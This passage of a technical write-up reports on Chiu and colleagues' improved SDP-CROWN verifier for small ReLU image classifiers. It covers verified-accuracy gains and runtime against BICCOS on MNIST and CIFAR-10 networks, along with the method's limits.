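Chiu and colleagues report that verified accuracy improved by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier on each network, or by 27 to 63.5 points with branch and bound. On the CIFAR-10 NOR network, for example, it rose 17 points, from 34.5% to 51.5%, a relative gain of almost half.

Even with branch and bound, the new method was faster than BICCOS on all five networks. BICCOS often came close to the 150-second limit per image. Without splitting, the new method was faster than the original SDP-CROWN on one network and took up to about three times as long on the others.

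On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the improvement over the original SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points without splitting. This fits the geometric-loss explanation, because the older enclosures were already nearly tight on these networks. Chiu and colleagues tested the changes separately on the ordinary networks. Free slopes improved the bounds, keeping the affine image improved them further, and adjusting the scaling factors gave the tightest bounds.

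The permitted changes are small. A radius of 8/255 lets one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values change by about a seventh of a level each. The five networks are also small, with 4,804 ReLU neurons for MNIST and 6,244 for CIFAR-10. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the best verified accuracy is still 11 to 14.5 percentage points below the attack limit.

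In these five tests, the method kept the affine image only at the first layer, so the results don't show how much this would help at deeper layers. The method supports only ReLU networks. Chiu and colleagues extend their theorem to boxes and other input sets, but all their experiments use Euclidean balls, so the benefit remains untested for boxes, which most of the ACAS Xu and VNN-COMP comparisons use.
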